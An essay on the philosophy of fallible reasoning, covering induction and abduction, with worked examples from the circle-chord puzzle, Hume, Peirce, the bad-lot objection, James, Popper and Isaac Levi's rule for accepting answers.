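# Whether intelligence that reasons by leaps must be fallible, and how far to trust AI that does

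## What a leap in reasoning is and what fallible means

A person, method or machine is fallible if it can reach a false conclusion, even if it never has. Philosophers have long connected fallibility with reasoning that goes further than its evidence, as when a doctor infers a disease from a handful of symptoms or a physicist infers a law from a few hundred measurements. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Alan Turing extended this connection to machines, claiming that an infallible machine could not be intelligent. The connection has since come to matter in practice, because AI systems now make discoveries and people have to decide whether to believe their answers and how much to let them do unsupervised.

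### Deduction and leaps

A leap in reasoning is a step to a conclusion that could be false even if all its premises are true. Deductive steps are not leaps, because their conclusions must be true if their premises are. For example, if all As are Bs and this thing is an A, then it must be a B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. The conclusion is sensible, but Louise may belong to the other four per cent. Philosophers call such inferences ampliative because the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Two forms are induction, which relies on observed frequencies, and abduction, in which we adopt a hypothesis because it would explain a surprising fact.

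A valid deduction also stays valid whatever else one learns, whereas a leap can lose its support even when the facts behind it are still true. Suppose Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and someone has just seen them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up, but it loses its support if we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle.

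The philosopher of science John Norton (2026) explains in *small-e empiricism, Briefly* why deduction alone can't take us from observations to scientific laws. A law covers more cases than anyone has observed, so it is logically stronger than the observations, and nobody can deduce a stronger statement from a weaker one. The mathematician George Polya made much the same point in *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* (1953), where he wrote that deduction by itself yields no essentially new knowledge of the world. A reasoner that refused every leap could know only what it had observed and what follows from that.

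### Points on a circle

If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight chord, the chords divide the disc into regions. One point has no chords, so the disc stays as one region. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. The obvious leap is to conclude that each new point doubles the count, so that n points would give 2^(n−1) regions and six points would give 32.

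Six points give 31. Jobbings (2008), in *Chords and regions*, sets out the correct formula, which holds as long as no three chords cross at the same spot:

regions = C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For five points the formula gives 5 + 10 + 1 = 16, and for six it gives 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. For seven points it gives 57 regions, whereas doubling would give 64.

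The proof starts with the empty circle, which is one region, and adds the chords one at a time. A new chord splits every region it passes through, and it passes through one more region than the number of earlier chords it crosses. The total number of regions is therefore one, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points makes a chord, so there are C(n,2) chords. Every set of four points makes exactly one crossing, where the diagonals of their quadrilateral meet, so there are C(n,4) crossings.

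Pascal's triangle explains why doubling worked up to five points. Harvey Mudd College's *Misleading Sequence* gives the same count as the sum of the first five entries in the triangle's row for n−1. A complete row adds up to 2^(n−1). Up to five points, the row has at most five entries, so the sum includes the whole row and is a power of two. The row for six points is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which adds up to 32, but the formula leaves off the last 1, so the count is 31.

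Someone who answers 32 has made all five counts correctly and seen a real pattern in them, but the conclusion is still false. A quick check can also mislead, because a person who draws six evenly spaced points will count 30 regions. With that spacing, three of the chords meet at the centre and the small triangle between them vanishes.

### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that claims about the world can never be proved the way claims in geometry can. In one of his examples, bread of a certain look has always nourished people, and they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning takes them from their past experience to that expectation.

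1. Reasoning is of two kinds. Demonstration establishes things whose denial is a contradiction, as in geometry. All other reasoning concerns matters of fact and depends on experience.
2. The step from past loaves to the next one assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. (Philosophers now call this assumption the Uniformity Principle.)
3. Demonstration cannot establish the assumption, because no contradiction follows if the future differs from the past. Anyone can conceive of snow that tastes of salt, or of trees that flourish in December and decay in June.
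4. Experience cannot establish it either. To argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has done so is to assume the very thing in question, or in Hume's phrase "going in a circle".
5. No third kind of reasoning remains, so no argument supports the assumption.

Scholars still dispute how much follows from this. On the usual, sceptical reading, past loaves give no reason at all to expect anything of the next one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, some scholars think Hume was making a psychological claim, that something other than reasoning carries the mind from past to future. Hume called it "custom", and he thought it might well err less than slow deliberate reasoning does. He also wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

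Leaps are fallible if past cases never guarantee the next one. This conclusion is weaker than Hume's, and it survives most of the replies to him. Some philosophers have tried to prove, without appeal to experience, that the next loaf will very probably nourish. If they succeeded, they would have answered the sceptic, but the next loaf could still be bad. Norton (2025), in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, reaches the weaker conclusion without Hume's dilemma. He argues that support strong enough to exclude every possibility of falsehood would count as deductive, so inductive support is fallible by definition. He sees no reason for despair, since support in the established sciences is so strong that people can treat it as assuring truth for practical purposes.

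However, an argument from definition shows only that any given leap can fail, not how often leaps do fail. A method that errs once in a billion tries is fallible in the same sense as one that errs every other time.

### Fallibilism

The general doctrine is called fallibilism, a word that comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Stephen Hetherington's *Fallibilism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the thesis that no belief ever has conclusive justification. This is a stronger claim than that people sometimes make mistakes, which would allow them to be infallible on other occasions. According to Rescher's *Fallibilism* (1998), the doctrine insists on the "tentativity" of scientific claims, not their falsity.

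The definition is hard to apply to mathematics. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be false, so it seems no one could hold it fallibly. Hetherington's solution is to call a belief fallible if the way of thinking that produced it can also produce false beliefs. In the circle problem, five points always give 16 regions, but a student who reached 16 by doubling still reached it fallibly, because doubling again gives 32 regions for six points, and the most there can be is 31.

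Most philosophers of knowledge accept fallibilism and also hold that people know a great deal. David Lewis was a notable dissenter, to whom it sounded wrong to say that someone knows a thing while possible sources of error remain. Norton, in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), replies that any scheme for infallible knowledge of the world must contain a hidden fallible inference, and would rather count strongly supported beliefs as knowledge without also requiring them to be true. They disagree largely over what to call "knowledge". Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer doesn't need to settle that, because the answer is equally likely to be wrong either way.

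### Guesses, assertions and checks

The number 32 does no harm as a guess, because a guess is a candidate to test, and a false one wastes only the effort of testing it. An assertion puts a statement forward as true, for others to rely on, so the same false number does damage once it appears in a textbook or a bridge design. The number of false ideas a reasoner has along the way is therefore a poor measure of how often it misleads anybody.

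As Polya described it, finished mathematics consists of proofs, but mathematicians have to guess a theorem before they can prove it, and guess the idea of the proof before they can fill in the details. Many such processes have two parts, a generator that proposes answers and a checker that tests them. The generator can be wrong most of the time without making the whole process unreliable. If the checker passes only what it has correctly proved, the process never produces a false theorem, though it may sometimes produce nothing.

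Reliability then depends on the checker. One that tested the doubling rule against only the first five circles would pass it, while requiring a proof would have caught the error. But no one can prove that the next loaf of bread will nourish us, and the only conclusive test is to eat it. People can also make mistakes when they check proofs. In "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of the *Treatise*, Hume observed that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are "certain and infallible" but the faculties that apply them are not. He concluded that every piece of reasoning needs a second judgment to check the first, though the second comes from the same faculties.

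A whole can also be less reliable than its parts. Norton discusses Henry Kyburg's lottery puzzle. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, there is excellent reason to believe that any particular ticket will lose, but anyone who asserts this of all thousand is certain to be wrong about one. Long chains of reasoning have a similar problem. If each of a hundred independent steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 37 per cent.

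A reasoner can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". That would have been a reasonable response to the question about six points. A reasoner that always abstains never asserts anything false, but it is useless.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated person who is 96 per cent confident that Louise speaks both languages, and equally confident about each of her fellow students, will be wrong about roughly four in every hundred. Good calibration doesn't make a reasoner less fallible, but it lets other people know how often to expect errors and plan for them.

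### Three ways fallibility might be inherent

People who say error is an unavoidable part of intelligence may mean any of three things, and there is a different kind of evidence for each. The answer 32 can illustrate all three.

One explanation for fallibility is that five cases do not entail a sixth. This is fallibility by logic, because the form of the inference leaves room for error whoever makes it, however intelligent they are. Hume imagined Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reason but no experience, and pointed out that Adam could not have inferred from the look of water that it would drown him. Norton likewise separates the fallibility of inductive logic from human frailty. This explanation rests on argument, and no experiment could overturn it. However, it applies only to leaps and gives no error rate.

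Another diagnosis is that the student ran out of time before drawing the sixth circle. Fallibility by limits comes from finite time, memory and data. It also affects deduction, such as adding up a long column of figures. Leaps have a further limit, because a reasoner can compare only the explanations it has thought of, and the best of those may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Showing that such a limit exists requires either a theorem about what a reasoner with given resources can do or measurements of one at work. A theorem's result depends on its assumptions, including whether the reasoner may abstain.

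The answer may instead have come from a program built to print a number after any five terms, with no way to print "I don't know". This is fallibility by design, and we can detect it by building the system differently and seeing whether the errors go away. Hetherington lists human sources of error, including poor eyesight, false memories, prejudice and clumsy concepts. Several look like this kind of fallibility. Spectacles, for example, correct short sight without changing the laws of logic. A high error rate in one system is therefore weak evidence that its successors must err as often. But even a successful redesign cannot make five circles entail the sixth.

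## Peirce on guessing as the source of new ideas, 1878 to 1913

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was more interested in how people come up with explanations than in Hume's question of what entitles anyone to expect the next loaf of bread to be like the last. He founded American pragmatism and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, earned his living in chemistry and in geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape. He wrote about abduction for almost fifty years and came to think that every new idea in science starts as a guess.

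### The form of an abduction

In 1878 Peirce presented abduction, which he then called "hypothesis", as deduction in reverse. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) gives his example. If every bean in a bag is white, we can deduce that any handful from that bag is white. Someone who finds a handful of white beans and infers that it came from the bag is reasoning in the opposite direction.

By 1903, in the lecture *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he had settled on three lines:

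1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The surprise in line 1 matters because, as Peirce explained in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), we learn nothing new from an event that fulfils our expectations, but one that upsets them makes us want an idea that will connect it to the rest of our experience.

Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, describes a case from radio astronomy. In 1964 and 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson pointed a horn-shaped antenna at parts of the sky that should have been silent and picked up noise. If nearby New York City were causing it, the noise would be a matter of course, so there was reason to suspect New York. The pigeons that had nested in the horn would also explain the noise, as would radiation from a recent atomic test near Hawaii. All three abductions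 have Peirce's form, but their hypotheses were false. The noise was radiation left over from the Big Bang, an explanation Penzias and Wilson came across in a casual conversation.

The guarantee disappears between lines 2 and 3. Line 2 lets us infer C from A, but the reasoner has C and wants to infer A, which is safe only if nothing except A could have produced C. *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction* (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2020) gives the example of an animal with horns, a beard and cloven hooves that chews the cud. Goats fit that description, so we suspect a goat, but it could be a Siberian ibex.

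Peirce allowed for this by making the conclusion cautious. Helmut (2016), a contributor to a mailing list on Peirce, argued that it is hardly a leap to say the white beans could be from the bag. Saying there is "reason to suspect" that they are from the bag is slightly stronger, but much weaker than saying that they are. In a 1905 letter, Peirce suggested wording the conclusion as "It is to be inquired whether A is not true." Penzias and Wilson had reason to investigate the pigeons, even though the pigeons turned out not to be responsible.

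### Where new ideas come from

Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*). He divided enquiry into three stages. Abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction works out what we should observe if it is true, and induction checks whether we do observe it. If New York had been the source, the noise should have been strong enough when the antenna pointed at the city, and it wasn't. That result ruled out one hypothesis but didn't supply another.

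In *The Three Cotary Propositions*, another text from 1903, Peirce wrote that the suggestion comes "like a flash" and is an act of "extremely fallible insight". He thought that the parts of the hypothesis are already in the mind and that only their combination is new.

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the hypothesis A already appears in line 2, so anyone who can write line 2 has already had the idea. Douglas Anderson replied that the two appearances of A may come to mind together, so that line 2 comes first only in logic. Mohammadian finds this reply incomplete because it leaves open that the idea came earlier, and because nothing in the three lines describes how anyone produces A. He reads Peirce as using "abduction" for two activities, an instinctive one that produces hypotheses and a deliberate one that ranks them for testing.

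The ranking depends largely on the resources needed to test each hypothesis. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce described hypotheses arriving in "an overwhelming flood", and made economy of money, time, thought and energy the leading consideration. Penzias and Wilson had good reason to test New York first, because they only had to turn the antenna, whereas ruling out the atomic test took a long period of observation. As Mohammadian reads Peirce, a high rank means that a hypothesis takes fewer resources to test, not that it is more likely to be true.

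In *Pragmatism*, from the same lectures as the three-line schema, Peirce also allowed onto the list any explanation that experiment could verify, unless there was some special reason against it. This leaves a great many candidates, so an enquiry can succeed in reasonable time only if good ones occur to people early.

### The guessing instinct

Peirce concluded that the human mind has some natural tendency to guess right. A physicist who meets a new phenomenon could attribute it to the positions of the planets, or to a magic word spoken by the dowager empress of China. Peirce thought that "trillions of trillions of hypotheses might be made", only one of them true, yet he believed that physicists get close to the right one within a dozen guesses. Human history has been too short for them to do that by chance. He compared this tendency to the instinct of a newly hatched chicken, which pecks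 at food without first working through every possible theory of what to do.

Peirce had earlier, in 1883, rejected the idea of a special fit between the mind and the universe. He argued that if abduction relied on such a fit, it would really be a deduction with a hidden premise about how well people guess.

A smaller number than Peirce's shows how much narrowing his argument requires. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true, and a physicist finds it within ten guesses. Someone guessing blindly would have this chance of doing as well:

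10 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 billion

A blind guesser making one guess per second would need about 16,000 years for an even chance of success. To succeed reliably in ten guesses, the physicist must in effect be working from a shortlist of ten that includes the truth, so something has already cut the number of possibilities by a factor of 100 billion.

We can also count this in yes-or-no questions. Each answer can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so it takes about 40 answers to pick one from a trillion. Choosing among the ten on the shortlist takes only about three of those answers, so the other 37 or so have to come before any testing. With a trillion trillion hypotheses and a dozen guesses, about 76 answers have to come before testing.

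But if the ten hypotheses on the shortlist are equally likely, the physicist's first guess is wrong nine times out of ten, even though it is 100 billion times more likely to be right than a random guess. This is why Peirce could say, in a passage that Paavola quotes, that human insight is "not strong enough to be oftener right than wrong" and also that its success rate is the most wonderful thing about us.

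### Instinct or survivorship

The history of science is a biased sample of guesses, because historians write about the hypotheses that worked, and an enquiry that ended after twelve bad guesses is much less likely to be remembered. Peirce's "dozen guesses" may therefore describe only the successful enquiries. In 1910 he argued that few "good retroductions" (his later name for abductions) had turned out to be quite false. If people call a guess good partly because it has held up, this claim is partly circular.

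A better test would count every guess, including the failures. In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, Peirce counted all the occasions on which later discoveries had tested his own guesses about historical facts, but there were only five. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between two answers each time would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

However, survivorship can't explain everything if there really are so many hypotheses. If a million investigators each made ten blind guesses at the trillion-hypothesis problem, they would cover at most ten million hypotheses, so the chance that anyone found the answer would be at most one in 100,000. Historians would usually have no success to remember. Something must therefore narrow the guesses, although nobody has measured by how much. The trillion is only an illustration, and the number of hypotheses depends on how finely we divide them. All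 the theories in which the planets are the cause could count as one hypothesis or as millions.

The narrowing could come from earlier science instead of an instinct. A physicist who has learned that the planets don't disturb laboratory equipment can reject all those millions of theories at once, and a scientific education could easily supply 37 yes-or-no answers.

It could also come from clues that people don't notice themselves using. Peirce told a story about a boat trip on which someone stole his watch and overcoat. He lined up the waiters, chatted with each of them and noticed nothing that pointed to the thief. He then told himself that he had to name somebody, and was immediately certain which man it was. He was right. When a detective asked why he suspected this waiter, he answered that he had "no reason whatever" but was entirely confident. Peirce later explained the guess by signs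 he had picked up unconsciously. He cited experiments he had run with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow in the 1880s, in which people detected changes of pressure on their fingertips more often than expected by chance, even when they were not conscious of any change.

The experiments are better evidence than the story, because Peirce might never have told it if he had accused the wrong waiter. Paavola accepts that people use such clues but warns that "instinct" may be only a name for an unexplained process. Peirce made this problem worse by using the word for habits from early training and tradition as well as inherited ones, so evidence that people guess well doesn't show that the ability is inborn.

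In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), Peirce wrote that the guessing instinct seemed to be proved in only two areas: how mechanical forces act, and how people and some animals think and feel. Elsewhere he linked these to the instincts for finding food and for reproducing. This pattern would make sense if evolution produced the ability, but it gives little reason to expect good first guesses about subjects that never affected our ancestors' survival.

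Another objection is that the argument is circular. K. T. Fann wrote in 1970 that the mind's affinity with nature is itself a hypothesis reached by abduction, and so can't be used to justify abduction. Peirce himself had warned in 1910 against begging the question. Bellucci and Pietarinen think the circularity is harmless, because Peirce only proposed the hypothesis by abduction and then wanted to test it by induction, checking how past abductions had turned out. That seems fair, but the test needs a representative sample, and one drawn from famous discoveries would leave out most of the failures.

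Peirce also trusted abduction for what he called "the reason of despair". No other kind of reasoning gives us new ideas, so we must either rely on our guesses or give up on learning anything beyond what we perceive. This is a good reason to keep guessing, but not to believe any particular guess.

### Security and uberty

In a letter from the autumn of 1913, a few months before he died, Peirce wrote that logicians should study the security and the "uberty" of each kind of reasoning. He described security as "approach to certainty" and uberty, an old word for fruitfulness, as "value in productiveness". Gary Richmond quotes the letter in the exchange with Helmut. He also quotes the Peirce scholar Nathan Houser, who takes Peirce to mean that reasoners must trade one quality for the other. Deduction offers the most security but little uberty, while abduction offers much uberty but almost no security.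 Richmond puts induction somewhere in between.

A trade-off between kinds of reasoning need not apply to a whole enquiry, because an enquiry can use all of them. Jon Alan Schmidt suggested in the same exchange that abduction provides the uberty, deduction the security and induction some of each. This resembles the division between a generator and a checker. Penzias and Wilson considered several false hypotheses and lost mostly time on them, some of it spent removing pigeons and cleaning up after them, but they still reached a well-supported result.

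Peirce argued in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* that validity and strength are the same thing only in deduction. In other kinds of reasoning, an argument is valid if it has the kind of strength claimed for it. A weak argument is "none the less logical for being weak", as long as nobody presents it as stronger than it is. He thought that most fallacies were abductions mistaken for stronger arguments.

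By this standard, too much confidence in a hypothesis can be a mistake in reasoning even when the hypothesis is true, though a false hypothesis is not itself such a mistake. Peirce's certainty about the waiter is an example. He claimed to be sure when he could name no grounds even for suspicion, and being right did not make his claim any better supported.

### Inference to the best explanation

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, which is meant to justify believing an explanation, not just investigating it. In its simplest form, one concludes that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than any available rival. Peirce had no notion of a "best" explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used abduction to find theories, whereas modern writers use it to assess them.

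Van Fraassen objected to this inference in 1989 on the grounds that the explanation chosen may be only "the best of a bad lot". Dellsén adapts one of van Fraassen's examples in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017). You hear scratching and little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You can think of only three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but they don't include the obvious explanation, which is a mouse.

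The objection is easy to express as a product of two probabilities:

chance that the best explanation is true = chance that the truth is among those considered × chance that it then ranks first

If the truth has only a 40 per cent chance of being among the hypotheses considered, even a perfect judge of explanations will be right at most 40 per cent of the time. Before the conversation that led them to the Big Bang, Penzias and Wilson could not have found the answer by comparing New York, the pigeons and the atomic test as explanations, however carefully they did it.

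Dellsén examines three attempts to rebut the objection. Peter Lipton proposed comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. If your lock is broken and your valuables are gone, you would compare "there was a break-in" with "there was no break-in". Dellsén points out that the negation doesn't explain anything, so the break-in would automatically be the better explanation, and so would almost any other hypothesis. Lipton also suggested an indirect comparison, but it amounts to comparing the negation with a more detailed story, such as a break-in at a particular time, and has the same problem.

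Lipton also argued that scientists can rank theories reliably only if their background theories are roughly true. Since they arrived at those theories by the same method, he reasoned, they must be good at thinking of true ones. Dellsén replies that "reliably" could mean two things. Scientists may be good at ranking theories by the evidence they have, but that evidence can favor a false theory. Until the 1950s or 1960s, geologists had better evidence for fixed continents than for Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. If "reliably" instead means ranking theories by how close they are to the truth, scientists cannot do that directly.

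Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that a bad lot is just bad input, and that even a valid deduction can reach a false conclusion from false premises. But the cheese example has no false premise. You did hear scratching, and the prank is the best of the three explanations you thought of. The reasoning goes from true premises to an improbable conclusion, which a valid deduction from certain premises never does. I think Dellsén is right about this, and the objection defeats the simple form of the inference.

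Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Alan Musgrave suggested in 1988 that the best explanation must also be good enough, although Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Dellsén prefers to return to something like Peirce's view and infer only that the best available hypothesis is the one to work with for now. A bad lot of hypotheses weakens that conclusion less, because a working hypothesis can be false and still be the most sensible one to investigate next.

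Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, keeps belief as the conclusion but requires more evidence for it. He starts with someone who finds a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames one flatmate without thinking of the other. The lot of explanations considered is bad only because the person was careless, so Davey requires that an explanation be compared with every other that is easily available, including those that would come to mind after a few calm minutes.

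Even careful reasoning to the best available explanation is not always enough to justify believing it. In the 1820s and 1830s, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory was the best available explanation of many facts about light, but physicists such as David Brewster withheld belief because it left other facts unexplained. Davey also imagines a search for Bigfoot in a little-known forest. After many failed searches, the best explanation may be that there is no Bigfoot, but the searchers know so little about the forest that their next discovery could change their minds.

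Davey therefore adds a second condition. We must have good reason to believe that the explanation would remain the best if scientific enquiry continued freely, even against rivals nobody has thought of yet. To show how this condition can be met, Davey borrows an argument from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining each one. In the same way, the physicist Jean Perrin ruled out all outside causes of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Any outside cause would have made the particles move in a coordinated pattern, and they did not.

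Davey's rule works only late in an enquiry, when people already know a great deal about the subject. He also acknowledges that evidence strong enough to satisfy the rule might justify the explanation directly, making the inference redundant. The rule protects us from unjustified beliefs, but a belief that satisfies both conditions can still be false, and later evidence can overturn it.

One of Davey's examples of a justified belief is Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits, which led astronomers to Neptune. General relativity has since replaced Newton's theory, but Davey still counts the explanation as correct because relativity gives nearly the same results for most planetary motion. Whether Newton's leap succeeded therefore depends on how exact an answer we need. Peirce made a similar distinction early in his career, in a passage reproduced in *Information = Comprehension × Extension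 • Selection 6* (2026). He wrote that almost every careful induction or hypothesis is false in some respect, but that careful inductions are nearly true.

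## Seeking truth against avoiding error, from James to Levi, 1896 to 1967

Peirce thought that a good abduction entitles us only to suspect a hypothesis. People often go further and believe it, and so risk a false belief. How much risk they should take depends partly on what they want from their beliefs. The American philosopher and psychologist William James argued in his 1896 lecture *The Will To Believe* that people want both to gain truth and to avoid error, and that these aims can conflict.

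### James and Clifford

James was replying to the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence (quoted in the University of Colorado's *Philosophy 1600*). Clifford's example, reprinted in Pepperdine University's *The Will to Believe*, is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea. Clifford thought the man would be just as guilty if the ship came home safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

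James pointed out that someone who avoids a falsehood doesn't necessarily gain a truth, since they may adopt another falsehood or end up believing nothing on the subject. A person could hold every truth by believing everything, but would then hold every falsehood too, and could avoid both by believing nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded. He thought Clifford's caution reflected a greater horror of being wrong and was no more rational than a bolder policy.

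The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a way to put numbers on this disagreement. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and suspending judgment is worth nothing either way. If a claim has probability p of being true, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W. This is positive only if

p > W ÷ (R + W)

If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, anything more likely than not is worth believing. If a false belief is 99 times as bad, a claim is worth believing only when its probability is above 99 per cent. James and Clifford could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to believe. An exam candidate who loses marks for wrong answers can use the same calculation to decide when to answer.

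James thought, however, that scientists can almost always wait for more evidence and should suspend judgment until it comes. He accepted belief that goes beyond the evidence mainly when a person has to choose, much depends on the choice, and the evidence can't settle it. His main example was religion, but one can reject his defence of religious faith and still accept that seeking truth and avoiding error are two different aims. He also thought that discovery needs some partiality, and that the most useful investigator is eager for one side to be right but equally nervous about being deceived.

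### Popper on content and probability

The formula above gives every truth the same value, so a person could collect truths very safely by believing only such things as "it will either rain tomorrow or not". Scientists want claims that tell them more. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations*, a book of essays from the early 1960s, that this makes high probability the wrong goal. His argument uses the multiplication rule for probabilities:

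P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true)

The last term is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at most P(A). Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a new drug lowers blood pressure and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it also prevents strokes. The chance that it does both is 30 per cent. Adding a claim to a theory can never raise the theory's probability, and leaves it unchanged if the claim already follows from the rest. This is a mathematical version of Peirce's contrast between security and uberty. Popper concluded that "a high probability cannot be one of the aims of science", because scientists are most interested in theories with high content.

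The rule only compares a theory with an expanded version of itself on the same evidence, so it doesn't imply that a precise theory of gravity is less probable than a vague theory of dreams.

Popper also made the stronger claim that a universal law has a probability of zero. A law covers infinitely many cases, and he treated its probability as an infinite product of numbers below one. But such a product can stay above zero. If the first loaf of bread has a 3/4 chance of nourishing us, the second has an 8/9 chance if the first did, the third has a 15/16 chance if the first two did, and so on, then the chance that every loaf nourishes us is exactly 1/2. The chances rise because each success counts as evidence about the next loaf, but Popper denied that past successes are evidence about future ones. His argument about content doesn't depend on the claim that laws have zero probability.

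In the book's first chapter, *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper described his early unease with the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler, which their admirers could use to explain practically anything. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority. If a theory fits whatever happens, no observation can show that it is false. But Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, so the astronomers who measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper therefore wanted scientists to propose bold conjectures, which are more likely to be false but easier to expose if they are, and then try hard to refute them.

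This is good advice for choosing what to test, but people also have to choose what to rely on. Popper thought a theory's success in past tests implied nothing about whether it would succeed again. Inductivists, who think past results can support predictions, reply that an engineer would then have no reason to build a bridge using a well-tested theory instead of an untested one. More than one theory can also survive the same tests, as in the circle problem, where both the doubling rule and the correct formula survived the first five.

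The philosopher Antony Eagle (2023) distinguishes the overall support for a hypothesis, which is its probability given all the evidence, from incremental support, which is the amount by which new evidence raises that probability. A bold theory can start with little overall support and gain a lot from each risky test it passes. Suppose a theory has a 1 per cent chance of being true and predicts a result that would otherwise have only a 5 per cent chance. If the result occurs, the theory's odds improve twentyfold, from 1:99 to 20:99, and its probability rises to about 17 per cent. A second success of the same kind raises it to 80 per cent and a third to almost 99 per cent.

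A theory with high content can therefore become highly probable, though never more probable than any of its parts. The calculation assumes that the result would be rare if the theory were false. The bad-lot problem still applies, because tests can't distinguish the theory from an unknown rival that predicts the same results.

### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi (1930–2018), an American philosopher in the pragmatist tradition of Peirce and James, combined truth and content in a single calculation in his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that Levi treated accepting a belief as a decision, to which the ordinary theory of rational choice applies.

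Suppose investigators are sure that one of four dishes made the guests at a wedding ill, and want to know which. On their evidence, the chicken has a probability of 0.6, the salad 0.2, the rice 0.15 and the cream 0.05. They can name a single dish, give a less definite answer such as "the chicken or the salad", or conclude only that it was one of the four, which amounts to suspending judgment.

Levi measured the content of an answer H as 1 − M(H), where M(H) is, in the simplest case, the share of the possibilities that H leaves open. Each dish has M = 0.25, so "the chicken" has a content of 0.75, "the chicken or the salad" has 0.5, and suspending judgment has none. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, derives the rule from a weighted average of the two aims, with a weight of a on truth:

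expected value = a × P(H) + (1 − a) × (1 − M(H))

Dividing every value by a and then subtracting the same number from each doesn't change which answer comes out best. If we write q for (1 − a) ÷ a, divide by a and subtract q, we get

P(H) − q × M(H)

The number q measures the inquirer's boldness, or how much they value content compared with truth. Levi kept it between 0 and 1. A contradiction rules out every possibility, so its P and M are both 0 and its value is 0. Suspending judgment has P and M equal to 1, so its value is 1 − q. If q were above 1, this value would be negative, and the inquirer would prefer a contradiction to suspending judgment.

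For an answer that names several dishes, P and M are the sums of the figures for each dish. Including a dish therefore improves the answer if its own P is greater than q × M and makes it worse if P is smaller. The best policy is to keep every rival whose probability is at least q × M and reject the others. (When the two are equal, Levi's tie-break favours suspending judgment, so the rival stays.)

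| Boldness q | Lowest probability kept (q × 0.25) | Accepted answer | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Chicken | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.175 | Chicken or salad | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | Chicken, salad or rice | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | Any of the four | 0% |

With q = 0.7, for example, "the chicken" is worth 0.6 − 0.175 = 0.425 and "the chicken or the salad" is worth 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45. Adding the rice lowers the value to 0.425. With q = 0.1, the investigators run no risk but learn nothing, since they already knew it was one of the four.

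The risk of error is the total probability of the rejected rivals. Anyone who accepts an informative answer while its rivals are still possible therefore runs some risk, however intelligent they are. But the size of the risk depends on the evidence as well as on boldness. If laboratory tests raised the chicken's probability to 0.97 and left 0.01 for each of the others, an inquirer with q = 0.7 would accept "the chicken" with only a 3 per cent risk of error.

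The risk of error also depends on which answers are available. Olsson notes that an earlier version of the theory, which Levi and the philosopher Carl Hempel devised independently, allowed only a single definite answer or complete suspension of judgment. Under that restriction, with the original probabilities and q = 0.7, "the chicken" is worth 0.425 and suspending judgment 0.3, so the investigators would have to accept "the chicken", and their risk would rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

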